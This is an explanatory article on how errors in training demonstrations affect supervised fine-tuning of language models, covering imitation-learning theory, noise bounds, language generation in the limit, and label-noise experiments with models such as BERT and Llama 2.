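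The result assumes that one of the candidate models matches the expert exactly and that the model uses the same parameters at every step, as transformers do. With separate parameters for each step, ln|Π| would grow in proportion to H, and so would the number of demonstrations needed. If the expert varies its answers, regret shrinks more slowly, as 1/√n, but still doesn't depend on H when R is fixed.

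In Foster and colleagues' experiments with a simulated walking robot, regret did not change with the length of the task. Their results for text generation were broadly similar but less clear.

The theorem also covers flawed demonstrators. But if they make errors at 1% of steps, and any error spoils the final result, a model that matches them perfectly will produce a correct 500-step answer in only 0.7% of samples. To do better, the model has to match the clean expert instead.

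### What noise at every step adds

Sriraman and colleagues asked how many demonstrations that takes. At each step, their noisy expert follows the clean expert with probability 1 − η and a source of corruption with probability η. Both depend on the text so far, including any errors in it. In the simplest setting, the learner knows both η and the corruption, so it can use forward correction, which chooses the candidate model whose noisy version best fits the demonstrations.

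The sharper bound also requires a domination condition. For any token that either the clean expert or a candidate model sometimes writes after a given text, the corruption's probability of writing that token must be at most a fixed number κ times the sum of the expert's and the model's probabilities.

Suppose the clean expert never begins an answer with "Sure", while one candidate model does so 1% of the time. In clean data, a single "Sure" would rule out the expert as the source. Now suppose the noise rate is 20% and a corrupted first token is "Sure" half the time. "Sure" then begins 10% of answers if the source is the expert and 10.8% if it is the candidate, and telling the two apart takes nearly 60 times as much data as before. The condition would hold here only with κ of at least 50. When the clean expert and the candidates are all deterministic, it always holds with κ = 1, because each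 of them gives probability 1 to the token it writes.

Under this condition, their Theorem 6 states that the squared Hellinger distance between the learned model and the clean expert is, with probability at least 1 − δ, at most of order

(1 + ηκ) · (1 − η)^(−H−2) · ln(|Π|/δ) / n

The last part is the bound for clean demonstrations. Noise multiplies it by a factor that grows exponentially with H, and the number of demonstrations needed for a given accuracy grows by the same factor. The table shows the main part of that factor for 500-step answers.

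| Noise rate per step | Error-free demonstrations | (1 − η)^(−500) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 61% | 1.6 |
| 0.5% | 8% | 12 |
| 1% | 0.7% | 150 |
| 2% | 0.004% | 24,000 |
| 5% | about 1 in 140 billion | 140 billion |

Ignoring constants, a task that needs 1,000 clean demonstrations could need about 1,600 at a noise rate of 0.1% and 150,000 at 1%. The guarantee is even weaker without the domination condition, because halving the distance then takes four times as many demonstrations instead of twice as many.

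### Why late steps become hard to learn

Proposition 1 in the same paper shows that the exponential factor is sometimes unavoidable. Its construction resembles a maze in which a guide writes directions through 499 junctions and then names one of two doors. Two candidate guides agree at every junction and differ only in which door they name. Any wrong turn leads to a dead end, where both would write the same thing.

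With clean directions, a single demonstration shows which door is right. With 1% noise, only about one demonstration in 150 reaches the doors, and the others contain no information about them. A learner then needs about 450 demonstrations for a 95% chance of seeing at least one that reaches the doors. At 0.1% noise, four demonstrations are enough for the same chance.

Greedy decoding would work if the model had learned which token was most common after each stretch of correct text. At every junction and at the doors, the correct choice has a large majority among the demonstrations with no earlier mistake. But the share of demonstrations without a mistake shrinks as the answer goes on. At 1% noise, it is 37% before step 100, 8% before step 250 and 0.7% before step 500.

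Neither a better training method nor exact knowledge of the noise can supply the missing information. Sriraman and colleagues prove an exponential lower bound for every algorithm that learns from a fixed set of demonstrations. They also prove that a learner can avoid the exponential growth by asking the noisy expert what to write next in the learner's own partial answers.

### How often the worst case arises

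The maze is difficult because one error makes the rest of the answer useless, and because nothing earlier in the answer helps the model learn which door to choose. Many real answers lack one or both of these features.

The same rule often applies throughout an answer. In a long column of additions, for example, a model can learn the same arithmetic from the first steps as from the last. At 1% noise, a 500-step demonstration contains on average about 98 correct steps before its first error. If a model can apply what it learns from those steps later in an answer, each demonstration is still about a fifth as useful even when an error ruins everything after it, which is far better than 1/150.

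Other errors don't spoil the text that follows. The contractor who misspelled "zucchini" could still write the rest of the shopping list correctly. Someone who adds 499 figures from a table headed "in thousands" may make one mistake and get the wrong total, but still convert that total to units at the end. The last step then teaches the model how to handle the heading, even though the final answer is wrong.

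In *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) tested errors that do not affect the reasoning that follows. They fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter model on 4,618 long solutions written by another model, after replacing some of the digits with random ones. Because they changed finished solutions, the later reasoning still followed from the original numbers. In other copies of the data, they disrupted the order of the reasoning.

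| Training data | Average accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks |
|---|---|
| None (original model) | 56.7% |
| Correct solutions | 66.3% |
| 50% of digits replaced | 64.2% |
| 70% of digits replaced | 62.0% |
| All digits replaced | 2.7% |
| All reasoning steps shuffled | 56.1% |

The digit results fit the classical limit for random errors. A random digit is right one time in ten, so replacing 70% of digits makes about 63% of them wrong, well below the 90% limit for ten labels. Replacing all of them makes 90% wrong, so the correct digit is no more common than any other. Li and colleagues didn't test any levels between 70% and 100%, so the experiment doesn't show exactly where accuracy collapses. Shuffling the steps, by contrast, removed the entire benefit of training, although it didn't change the content of any step.

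Theory also covers errors introduced after the expert has finished. *Robust Imitation Learning from Corrupted Demonstrations* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2022) lets an adversary alter any fixed share of the recorded steps below one half. Its method divides the steps into batches small enough that most contain no altered step, then scores a model by its median batch. It needs nearly as few examples as ordinary imitation of a clean expert, though an error that scales with the altered share remains. Length causes no exponential growth here because the unaltered steps still come from the expert's successful runs. This setting fits a faulty recording or conversion script better than a contractor who reasons onward from a mistake.

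Pretraining may matter even more, because a pretrained model may already be able to carry out most steps, whereas in the maze the demonstrations are the only source of information about the doors. In *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words*, Yu, Liang and colleagues (2026) used a small language model to generate 16 solutions to each of 3,000 mathematics problems. They then trained other models on either the 22,222 solutions with correct final answers or the 25,778 with wrong ones.

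Every demonstration in the second set contained an error, yet the models trained on it reached 97.7% of the accuracy of those trained on the first. They even improved on problems for which the training data contained only wrong solutions, with one 4-billion-parameter model gaining 21.5 percentage points.

Yu and colleagues conclude that the demonstrations mainly taught the models to organise knowledge they already had into long, step-by-step reasoning. A wrong final answer can also come from a single late mistake, so many of the steps may have been correct. The experiment is weaker evidence about demonstrations that have to teach something the models didn't learn in pretraining, such as a company's own procedure.

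Errors may also be unevenly distributed within an answer. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) disputes the claim that a 1% error rate per token must ruin long outputs, arguing that errors concentrate on a few key tokens and that later tokens can correct earlier ones. If only 20 of 500 steps carried a 1% risk of error and the rest carried none, 82% of answers would be error-free.

*A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* (2025) found the opposite pattern on repetitive tasks. Accuracy over whole sequences fell faster than it would have if errors were independent, because earlier steps affected the error rate of later ones. Both papers study model-generated text, but either pattern could occur in human demonstrations. A contractor might check the few figures that matter most, or get tired towards the end of a long solution.

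### Errors that spoil whole answers

Some errors affect an entire answer. Suppose one contractor in ten misunderstands an instruction and writes an irrelevant answer, while the other nine write flawless ones. Then 90% of the demonstrations are clean, whether they have 5 steps or 500.

Sriraman and colleagues leave corruption of whole answers to future work, but their Theorem 6 covers a simple version if we treat the whole answer as one choice. With H = 1, κ = 1 and η = 10%, the noise factor is about 1.5, regardless of the answer's actual length. As before, this assumes the learner knows the corruption.

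A noise rate of 10% per answer can therefore do far less harm than a rate of 1% per step. As with single labels, a model that exactly fits data with 10% noise per answer is right in 90% of samples. Greedy decoding is right every time if the nine careful contractors all write the same answer.

Cleaning the data is also easier when errors affect whole answers than when they occur at individual steps. A developer who deletes every flawed answer from 10,000 demonstrations of 500 steps each keeps 9,000 if 10% of answers are flawed, but only about 66 if 1% of steps are. In the second case, the developer would do better to cut each answer off at its first mistake.

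Human demonstrations probably contain both kinds of error. An annotator who doesn't read the prompt is likely to get the whole answer wrong, while a copying or arithmetic mistake occurs at one step and may or may not affect the rest.

### When no model can fit the errors

All the guarantees so far assume that some candidate model fits the demonstrations, at least after the learner accounts for the noise. This assumption may fail if the model is too small to represent the distribution, or if the contractors used information that is not in the prompt. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) analyzes this case. If the best available model is at a squared Hellinger distance of ε² from the data, minimizing log loss can select one whose squared distance is of order ε²H, up to a constant maximum. The loss of quality can therefore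 grow with length again, even with unlimited data.

A small example shows how choosing a model by log loss can go wrong. Suppose 99% of 500-step demonstrations are entirely correct and 1% repeat one wrong token at every step. The developer has two models, neither of which adjusts its predictions to the text already written. Model A gives the wrong token a probability of one in a million at every step, and model B gives it 1%.

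When sampled, model A writes an error-free answer 99.95% of the time and model B only 0.7%. But model A gives the rare bad answers such low probability that its average log loss is about 69, compared with 28 for model B. Minimising log loss therefore selects model B, which turns a 1% chance of a bad answer into a 1% chance of error at every step.

Greedy decoding from either model would still give the correct answer. A more flexible model would avoid the problem even when sampling, because it could learn that a wrong first token means the rest will be wrong too, and so keep those errors out of its good answers. Its log loss would be about 0.06.

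Changing the loss on individual tokens can't always remove the dependence on length. Rohatgi and colleagues constructed an example in which any method that adds up token-by-token losses is worse than the best available model by a factor of order H. The example is rather special because its models use separate parameters for each step and the best of them is extremely close to the data.

Scoring whole answers can avoid the extra factor. The ρ-estimator compares every pair of models on complete answers, using a bounded score instead of the logarithm so that a few terrible answers can't dominate the result. With enough data, the model it selects is at most a constant times as far from the data as the best available model, regardless of answer length.

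If 1% of whole answers are bad and the clean expert is among the candidates, the ρ-estimator's error therefore stays proportional to that 1%, even without any information about the corruption. This guarantee doesn't help with 1% noise at each of 500 steps, because 99.3% of the demonstrations then differ from the clean expert's answers and the clean expert fits the data poorly.

The ρ-estimator is impractical for large models because training has to search for the best model and its strongest rival at the same time. For a simplified class of language models with fixed features, Rohatgi and colleagues proved that, under a standard cryptographic assumption, no efficient algorithm can keep the factor constant as answers grow longer. For models in this class with a vocabulary of two tokens, they found efficient algorithms that reduce the factor from about H to H/K for any fixed K, though a larger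 K requires more computation.

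## What changes when many answers are right and none is marked wrong?

Most of the theory so far assumes that each prompt has one correct answer, so when two demonstrators disagree, at least one of them is wrong. Many instructions have several good answers, so demonstrators can disagree without making a mistake.

Suppose four contractors are each asked to prove that the sum of two odd numbers is even. One uses algebra, one draws pairs of dots and one uses remainders. The fourth checks that 1 + 3, 5 + 7 and 9 + 11 are even and declares the statement proved. Each answer appears once, so a majority vote has no winner, and the counts can't be used to tell the invalid proof from the valid ones.

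A larger dataset can make the vote misleading. If 90% of contractors write valid proofs, spread evenly over 100 wordings, each valid wording has a share of 0.9%. If the other 10% all write the same invalid proof, it is by far the most common answer. In general, with v equally common correct answers and a single shared wrong one, a correct answer is the most common only while

η < 1/(1 + v)

For 100 wordings, the limit is about 1%. Greedy decoding may still avoid the invalid proof, because it picks one token at a time and most valid proofs may begin the same way. For an arithmetic problem, a developer could count votes for the final number instead of the whole solution, but a proof or a summary has no such number.

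### Assuming a simple standard instead of a simple demonstrator

A learner that cannot rely on votes needs some other assumption. *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* (Joshi, Li and colleagues, 2025) treats each complete answer as a single choice. Every prompt has a set of correct answers, but the learner sees only the one the demonstrator gives, and no answers marked as wrong. Its goal is to answer new prompts correctly about as often as the demonstrator does.

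Foster and colleagues' guarantee for log loss assumes that the demonstrator is one of |Π| candidate models, so the candidates have to describe how particular people write, including how they choose among equally good wordings. Joshi and colleagues assume instead that the true standard of correctness is one of |R| candidate standards, and they let the demonstrator choose among the correct answers in any way. For mathematics, the candidates then have to describe what makes a solution valid, but not how particular students write solutions.

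If the demonstrator is always right, this assumption is the weaker of the two. Any list of candidate demonstrators can be converted into a list of standards that is at most as long, by counting every answer a demonstrator ever gives as correct under that demonstrator's standard. But a single standard can allow a vast number of demonstrators. If it accepts three answers to each of 100 prompts, and a demonstrator picks evenly among one or more of them, there are seven possible sets of answers to pick from for each prompt, which makes 7^100 possible demonstrators.

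No learner can tell from a limited dataset which of these demonstrators produced it, but a learner may be able to answer correctly without knowing. In the extreme case where every answer is acceptable, a model is perfectly accurate without any training, even though it cannot predict what the demonstrator would write for a new prompt.

### How log loss can pick the wrong standard

Joshi and colleagues give a small example in which minimising log loss fails under their assumption. Restated in terms of proofs, the example has two marking schemes for one theorem. 100 proofs are correct under the algebra scheme and 101 under the geometry scheme, but only one proof, P, is correct under both. The geometry scheme is the true standard, and the demonstrator always writes P.

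The developer has one model for each scheme, and each model chooses uniformly among the proofs its scheme accepts. The algebra model gives P a probability of 1/100 and the geometry model gives it 1/101, so the algebra model has the lower log loss per demonstration, 4.605 against 4.615, however many demonstrations there are. But 99 of the algebra model's 100 proofs are wrong, so its accuracy is 1%, even though the demonstrator never makes a mistake. Greedy decoding doesn't help, because the model gives all 100 proofs the same probability.

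Log loss fails here because neither model matches a demonstrator who always writes P. The developer could add a model for every possible way of choosing among correct answers, but then the set of models may be too flexible. Suppose every prompt is a yes-or-no question whose correct answer is "no". One candidate standard accepts only "no", and a lenient one accepts both answers. A model that answers "no" to every training prompt and "yes" to every other prompt satisfies the lenient standard and has the lowest possible log loss on the training data, but it is almost always wrong if those prompts rarely recur.

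A model that always answers "no" has the same log loss, and a real network trained on these data would very probably behave that way. The construction proves only that log loss does not rule out the bad model.

### Learning without knowing which answers were wrong

Joshi and colleagues' own learner does not try to match the demonstrator's distribution. It starts by giving every candidate standard a weight of 1. For each prompt, it then takes three steps:

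1. It outputs the answer for which the standards that accept it have the largest total weight.
2. It sees the demonstrator's answer and sets the weight of every standard that rejects that answer to zero.
3. It doubles the weight of every standard that accepts the demonstrator's answer but rejects the learner's own.

In the example with two marking schemes, this learner writes P immediately, because both schemes accept it.

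The learner chose the answer with the most weight, so step 2 removes at least as much weight as step 3 adds, and the total never grows. Each mistake doubles the weight of the true standard, which a correct demonstration never eliminates. After M mistakes its weight is 2^M, which cannot exceed the starting total of |R|, so the learner makes at most log₂|R| mistakes. With a million candidate standards, that is 19 mistakes, even though nobody tells the learner which of its answers were wrong. Without step 3, the learner could make nearly 500,000 mistakes.

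If demonstrators sometimes err, step 2 could eliminate the true standard. Joshi and colleagues therefore use a softer version that lowers weights instead of setting them to zero. Suppose the demonstrators' accuracy is at most Δ below the best possible. After m demonstrations, the learner's accuracy falls short of theirs by an amount of order

√(Δ · log|R| / m) + log|R| / m

With a million standards, a million demonstrations and demonstrators who are wrong 10% of the time, the full bound guarantees an accuracy of about 88% with 99% probability. More data brings the guarantee closer to the demonstrators' 90% accuracy but never above it, whereas a clean expert would score 100%.

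The earlier example of tables in thousands, where contractors answer 870 in 80% of cases and 870,000 in the rest, shows why this learner's guarantee cannot be stronger. Suppose one candidate standard accepts only 870 for the table prompts and another accepts only 870,000. The guarantee has to hold whichever standard is true, so the learner must be correct at least as often as the contractors under both. It must therefore answer 870 at least 80% of the time and 870,000 at least 20% of the time, which reproduces the contractors' mixture of answers. A model trained with log loss does the same when it samples.

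The method is also far from practical, because a direct implementation stores a weight for every standard. If the standards are networks with N parameters of 32 bits each, there can be 2^(32N) of them. Joshi and colleagues leave open how to approximate the method, how to use a model's pretraining to choose the candidate standards, and whether the result would beat ordinary SFT.

### Generating from valid examples alone

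Theorists also study learning from correct examples in a simpler setting without prompts, which Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan introduced in 2024 as language generation in the limit. A "language" here is any infinite set of strings, such as all valid proofs of a theorem. The learner, called the generator, knows a possibly infinite list of candidate languages. An adversary secretly picks one as the target and reveals its strings one at a time, in any order that eventually includes every string. After each one, the generator outputs a string. It succeeds if, from some point on, every output is in the target language and has not yet appeared in the data.

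Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that for every countable collection of languages, some generator succeeds, even though identifying the target language is often impossible. Suppose the strings are numbers and the data so far are 4, 8 and 12. The target could be the multiples of 4 or all the even numbers. The generator can output 16 without identifying the target, because 16 is in both.

With clean data, a generator can discard any language that lacks one of the revealed strings, then output strings that the remaining languages share. An invalid string could make it discard the target language. In *Generation from Noisy Examples*, Raman and Raman (2025) let the adversary insert any finite number of invalid strings without revealing their number or positions, and proved that a generator can still succeed for every countable collection of languages.

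Mehrotra, Velegkas and colleagues (2025) give a short argument for this in *Language Generation with Infinite Contamination*. For each language on the list, they add every version that differs from it by finitely many strings. The longer list is still countable, and one of its entries matches the contaminated data exactly, so a generator built for clean data will eventually produce new strings from that entry. The entry contains only finitely many invalid strings, and the adversary eventually reveals them all, after which the generator's new strings are valid.

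This result does not limit how many examples a generator needs before it succeeds. Raman and Raman showed that even for some pairs of languages, no generator is guaranteed to succeed after a fixed number of examples that doesn't depend on how many are bad. If that number can grow with the number of bad examples, such a guarantee is possible for every finite collection of languages.

For simple languages, bad strings add little to the number of examples needed. *On the Sample Complexity of Language Generation in the Limit* (Butoi and Cotterell, 2026) studies finite collections of regular languages, which a machine with a fixed number of states can recognise. With k bad strings and |C| languages, the paper's bound on the number of examples rises by k|C|. For three languages over a two-letter alphabet, each recognised by a three-state machine, the bound is 2^27, or about 134 million examples,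 with clean data, and ten bad strings add 30 more. For context-free languages, which can describe nested structures such as matching brackets, no computable bound exists even with clean data.

A single invalid string can matter more in infinite collections. Li and Zhang (2026), in *Characterizing the Effect of Noise in Language Generation in the Limit*, proved that for some collections, success can be guaranteed after a set number of examples if the data is clean, but not if it contains one invalid string. If a collection still allows this guarantee with one invalid string, it also allows it with any other fixed number of them.

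### When bad examples keep arriving

Mehrotra and colleagues proved that a generator can succeed for every countable collection even if infinitely many strings are bad, as long as the bad strings' share of the data tends to zero. For example, the adversary could insert a bad string at positions 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, which makes 1,000 bad strings in the first million. The result holds even if the adversary also withholds infinitely many valid strings.

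Their generator sets a limit for each language on the share of examples that may fall outside it: 1/4 for the first language on the list, 1/8 for the second, 1/16 for the third and so on. A language that exceeds its limit moves down the list. The target eventually stops moving, because its share of bad examples tends to zero. The limits add up to one half, so the target and the languages that stay ahead of it have at least half of the examples in common. The generator outputs new strings from this overlap.

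If the share of bad examples does not shrink, success can be impossible. The adversary could alternate between strings from two languages that don't overlap. Half of the data is then bad whichever language is the target, and nothing in the data shows which half.

A variation on this argument works when fewer examples are bad. Suppose there are ten candidate languages, each containing every number except those ending in a particular digit. The adversary reveals 1, 2, 3 and so on. Whichever language is the target, the share of bad examples approaches 10%. Any number the generator outputs is invalid in one of the ten languages, so no generator can be sure of avoiding mistakes forever.

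Mehrotra and colleagues give an exact condition for success when at most a share c of the examples is bad. If several languages could each have produced the same data at that noise rate, they must have infinitely many strings in common. Any nine such languages meet this condition at a rate of 10%, because each excludes at most a tenth of the examples, which leaves at least a tenth that belong to all nine.

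Avoiding all mistakes from some point on is a strict goal, though. In the example with ten languages, a generator that chooses the last digit at random is wrong only 10% of the time, whichever language is the target. Kleinberg, Peale and Reingold (2026), in *Mistake-Bounded Language Generation*, proved a similar guarantee for every finite collection by adapting Joshi and colleagues' learner. They treat the strings revealed so far as the prompt and any new string from the target language as a correct answer. If M of the revealed strings are bad, the generator makes at most

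(1 + 2γ)M + log₂|C| / γ

mistakes, where γ is a step size between 0 and 3/4. With a million languages, 100,000 examples and 10,000 bad strings, a step size of 0.03 limits the generator to about 11,260 mistakes, or 11.3%. With more data and smaller steps, the limit approaches 10%.

No generator can guarantee a lower error rate than that for every collection. In the example with ten languages, each output is wrong for exactly one possible target, so the error rates for the ten targets add up to 100%, and at least one must be 10% or more.

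### From strings to instructions

Developers who collect more demonstrations from the same contractors should expect about the same error rate. The results for a constant share of bad examples therefore apply to most SFT projects. The stronger guarantees would apply only if the error rate fell towards zero as the dataset grew.

The proofs also suggest that errors do less harm when the plausible standards overlap. If it is unclear whether a table's heading applies, 870 and 870,000 cannot both be right, but "870, in the units of the table" is true either way. Mehrotra and colleagues' generator searches for outputs of this kind, but log loss does not favor them.

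These theorems leave out much of what makes an answer useful. They involve no prompt, so any new valid string counts as a success. Mehrotra and colleagues point out that a generator of English could succeed by writing "I generated 1", "I generated 2" and so on. They also considered generators that must cover a positive fraction of the target language. This is possible for every countable collection of languages if there are finitely many bad strings, but impossible for some collections if there are infinitely many, even if the share of bad strings tends to zero. It becomes possible again if the adversary cannot present difficult strings much earlier than easy ones.

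The generator also knows the full list of candidate languages in advance and, in most of these results, has unlimited time to search it. A developer has no such list of standards for good answers, but can ask someone whether a particular answer is acceptable. Butoi and Cotterell found that a limited number of truthful replies to such questions can sometimes exponentially reduce the number of examples needed.

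## How much do wrong demonstrations damage a fine-tuned model?

Researchers can test the random-noise theory by corrupting a known share of the answers in a dataset and fine-tuning a language model on the result. If fewer than half of the labels in a two-label task are wrong at random, and the dataset is large enough, greedy decoding should be about as accurate as it is after training on correct labels. In experiments, a noise rate of 20% usually lowers accuracy by only a few points, but 40% can lower it far more. Concentrated errors tend to do more harm than random ones. Wrong answers on one subject can also change how a model behaves on others, which the theory does not cover.

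### Flipping labels at a set rate

In *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning*, Li and Sen (2026) fine-tuned three language models on 10,000 Yelp reviews, each labelled positive or negative. They flipped the labels of 20%, 30% or 40% of the reviews. In other copies of the data, they kept the labels and put typing errors in about a tenth of the words of the affected reviews. They trained the models for three passes over the data and tested them with greedy decoding on 1,000 correctly labelled reviews. The table shows the percentage of test reviews that each model classified correctly.

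| Model (parameters) | Clean data | 20% of labels flipped | 30% flipped | 40% flipped | Typos in 40% of reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (124 million) | 91.3 | 90.7 | 88.8 | 75.5 | 90.9 |
| Qwen2 (0.5 billion) | 94.4 | 90.7 | 81.6 | 57.7 | 94.2 |
| Llama-2 (7 billion) | 94.1 | 91.6 | 95.1 | 85.1 | 94.1 |

Typos had almost no effect, probably because a misspelled review is still positive or negative, so its label stays correct. *Fine-Tuning on Noisy Instructions* (Alajrami, Tan and Aletras, 2025) found much the same for longer answers. The researchers deleted, shuffled, replaced, inserted or misspelled words in the instructions of a 122,806-example dataset, but left the answers unchanged. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen-2.5 model solved 80.0% of GSM8K problems after training on damaged instructions only, compared with 80.6% after training on intact ones.

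The results for flipped labels are irregular. Llama-2 did better with 30% of its labels flipped than with none. When Li and Sen repeated the 40% run with three other random seeds, which change the order of the data and the starting values of the trained weights, Llama-2 scored 95.7%, 83.5% and 27.2%. The last figure is far below the 50% expected from guessing, so the model must have reversed many labels or often produced neither label. With so much variation between runs, the single runs in the table don't show which model tolerates noise best.

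Some of the noise was also not random. According to the paper's appendix, GPT-2 scored 75.5% when the reviews to mislabel were chosen by "influence-based selection", which presumably targets those with the greatest effect on the trained model. With randomly chosen reviews, it scored 82.3%. Random flips therefore lowered its score by 9 points instead of 16. If Li and Sen chose the flips for the other two models in the same way, those models' drops are also larger than random noise would cause.

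They also tested two tasks with many possible answers. For questions about a passage, they replaced correct answers with answers to other questions. These wrong answers vary widely, so the correct answer should remain the most common even when well over half of the answers are wrong. Yet at 40% noise, Qwen2's score for overlap with the correct answers fell from 68.0 to 49.7. Llama-2's fell from 85.7 to 52.2 at 30% noise but only to 73.9 at 40%. For English-to-French translation, they replaced correct translations with unrelated French sentences, and Llama-2's score fell only from 52.0 to 50.4.

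### How memorisation can defeat the majority

The theorem of Priebe and colleagues describes what happens as the data grow without limit, so losses like these don't contradict it. With 40% of their labels wrong, 10,000 reviews are far from that limit. By the inverse-square rule from Angluin and Laird's bound, they are equivalent to about 10,000 × (1 − 0.8)², or 400, correctly labelled reviews. The correct label's lead is also small enough for chance to matter, which may be one reason the seeds gave such different results.

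The theorem also assumes that the model's estimates converge to the true label probabilities. If a review's label has a 40% chance of being flipped, the model should give the correct label a probability of 0.6. But each review occurs only once in the data, with one label, and a large model can lower its training loss by memorising that label. Memorising all 10,000 labels reduces the average training loss to almost zero, compared with 0.67 for a model that gives every correct label a probability of 0.6.

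Memorisation harms new answers when the model treats a new review like a similar one from its training data. If a model copies the recorded label of the most similar training review, and the two reviews always have the same true sentiment, it will be right only 60% of the time at 40% noise. Averaging the labels of hundreds of similar reviews would make it nearly perfect. Qwen2's 57.7% accuracy at 40% noise is about what copying would produce, but its 90.7% at 20% noise is well above the 80% expected from copying. Memorisation is thus a plausible explanation, but Li and Sen did not test it directly.

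Zhu, Hedderich and colleagues (2022), in *Is BERT Robust to Label Noise?*, tracked this process in BERT, a 2018 language model that developers often fine-tune to classify text. They trained it to sort news stories into four topics after replacing 40% of the labels at random. Its accuracy on correctly labelled stories rose to a peak, then dropped sharply as it memorised the wrong labels. Stopping training at the peak avoided most of the damage.

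A developer can find the peak using noisy labels. With two possible labels and 40% noise, a model that is always right agrees with 60% of the noisy labels in a validation set, which is data held back from training. The copying model agrees with only 52% (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). A fall in agreement can therefore show the developer that memorisation has begun. This doesn't work for mistakes that contractors share, because the validation answers contain them too.

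### Random and concentrated errors at the same rate

The clearest recent comparison comes from *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (Khan and Misri, 2026), which fine-tuned a small, 395-million-parameter classifier that chooses between named options, such as the department that should handle a support ticket. A language model had written and labelled all 2,818 training examples. Trained on the original labels, the classifier was right on 86.9% of test items.

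Khan and Misri then corrupted 20% of the labels in two ways. Replacing them with randomly chosen wrong options lowered accuracy by 3.4 points. Replacing each with the wrong option that clean models most often confused with the right one lowered it by 7.4 points. Random errors had no detectable effect at 10%, and at 40% they lowered accuracy by 8.7 points, only slightly more than confusable errors did at 20%.

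The correct label kept an 80% share under both random and confusable errors at 20% noise, so neither should have mattered with unlimited data. With limited data, the share of the most common wrong label matters. In a question with 12 options, random errors give each wrong option about 1.8%, while confusable errors give one of them the full 20%. The correct option's lead falls from 78 points to 60, which by the inverse-square rule requires 1.7 times as many examples.

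The measured difference was somewhat larger. Khan and Misri estimated that their dataset was worth about 1,100 clean examples when its errors were random and about 455 when they were confusable, a ratio of 2.4. Each estimate rests on one run and a fitted curve, so the excess may be due to chance. It could also arise because the researchers used the test items to find out which wrong options models confuse, which may exaggerate the harm on those items. They didn't test errors concentrated on an arbitrary wrong option, so the experiment can't separate the effect of repeating an error from the effect of its plausibility.

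Two other results fit the theory well. Random errors at a 20% rate lowered the score by 5.6 points when the researchers used half the data, compared with 3.4 points when they used all of it. At 40% random noise, the classifier was right 78% of the time but gave its chosen option an average probability of only 54%. A model that had learned the noisy distribution would give the correct option about 60%. The researchers also calibrated the probabilities on noisy labels, which may explain part of the low confidence.

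Pretraining seems to provide some protection. A simple classifier based on word counts and character sequences, trained on the same corrupted labels, lost 6.9 points at 20% random noise, about twice as much as the pretrained model. At 40% noise, it lost 19.5 points with random errors and 35.1 with confusable ones.

Errors in Khan and Misri's test depended only on the correct label, but earlier work on BERT included errors that depended on the text. When Zhu and colleagues randomly replaced 70% of the labels in the four-topic news dataset, accuracy fell by only about 10%. In theory, a classifier with four topics can tolerate up to 75% random noise, so 70% was within the limit. They also used Hausa and Yorùbá news labelled by simple rules, such as assigning a text to "Africa" if it named an African country or capital. About half of the Hausa labels were wrong, and accuracy fell by up to 35%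 compared with training on correct labels.

A rule of this kind makes the same mistake every time. If a sports report mentions Nairobi, the rule will label it "Africa", and so will a model that has learned the rule. Early stopping does little against such errors because they form a pattern that the model can learn as quickly as the right one. Zhu and colleagues found that BERT's loss separated correct from wrong labels well for random noise but much less well for the rule-labelled texts.

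The English dataset had 108,000 training examples and the Hausa dataset about 2,000, which complicates the comparison, but size may not explain the difference. By the same inverse-square rule, the English dataset with 70% random noise is equivalent to about 480 clean examples, and the Hausa dataset would be equivalent to about 290 if its errors were scattered. BERT may also be worse at Hausa than at English, which would make the comparison harder to interpret.

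Forward correction did not solve the problem, even with the true noise matrix. Zhu and colleagues tried it and three other remedies on BERT, and the best of them improved on ordinary training with early stopping by less than 1.5 points on the rule-labelled data. The matrix describes how often reports on each topic get each label, but it doesn't show that the errors fall on reports that mention a capital city.

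Errors that imitate human disagreement can harm one task much more than another. In *Handling Realistic Label Noise in BERT Text Classification*, Agro and Aldarmaki (2023) replaced labels with those of dissenting annotators, following Chong and colleagues. When BERT labelled parts of speech in tweets, 10% noise lowered its accuracy from 91.0% to 82.1%, almost as much as if it had learned every error. When it judged whether one sentence follows from another, even 30% noise lowered its accuracy only from 85.0% to 82.0%. The second dataset was about 30 times larger, and Agro and Aldarmaki also suggest that many of its sentence pairs are ambiguous, so that some of the "wrong" labels were defensible. They didn't test random errors, so their experiment can't show how much of the harm in the first task came from the pattern of errors.

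*SIMIT* (2026) makes a related point about models that learn from labels they generate themselves. Training on wrong labels reinforces a model's mistakes if those labels fall on cases it already gets wrong, whereas the same number of errors spread independently of the input might do no lasting harm. Demonstrators can have a similar effect if they share a misconception that appears in the model's pretraining text.

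### False answers with false reasoning

A wrong demonstration often includes an argument for its conclusion, whereas a flipped label is only a single wrong word. In *Unveiling Imitation Learning*, Cho (2024) tested the effect of such demonstrations using about 20,000 questions on science, common sense, mathematics and programming. For most questions, ChatGPT wrote one explanation of the correct answer and another defending a randomly chosen wrong option. Cho fine-tuned two 13-billion-parameter models on mixtures of correct and wrong explanations and tested them on 16 benchmarks, including MMLU, a set of four-option questions on academic and professional subjects.

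| False demonstrations | Llama 2, average of all benchmarks | Llama 2, MMLU | LLaMA 1, MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 57.0% | 57.5% | 53.0% |
| 25% | 55.8% | 54.4% | 50.0% |
| 50% | 54.1% | 52.7% | 48.1% |
| 75% | 51.1% | 49.3% | 39.4% |
| 100% | 45.7% | 19.7% | 26.5% |

The models lost little accuracy when up to 50% of the demonstrations were wrong, and there was no abrupt change at 50%. At 75%, the limit for four options with wrong answers chosen at random, the demonstrations contain no information about which option is right. Llama 2 still answered 49.3% of MMLU questions correctly then, so it was presumably relying on pretraining.

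When every demonstration is false, the correct option never appears as an answer, so the data again have a clear pattern. A model can fit it by working out the right answer and giving a different one. Guessing would score about 25% on MMLU, so Llama 2's 19.7% suggests that it had partly learned to do this. Llama 2 is the stronger of the two models, yet it scored lower than LLaMA 1 here, as one would expect if avoiding the right answer requires knowing it. When Cho retrained the fully corrupted model on correct demonstrations, it recovered most but not all of its accuracy.

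Memorisation seems to have played a smaller role in this experiment. Over five passes through the data, more training consistently lowered accuracy only when all the demonstrations were false.

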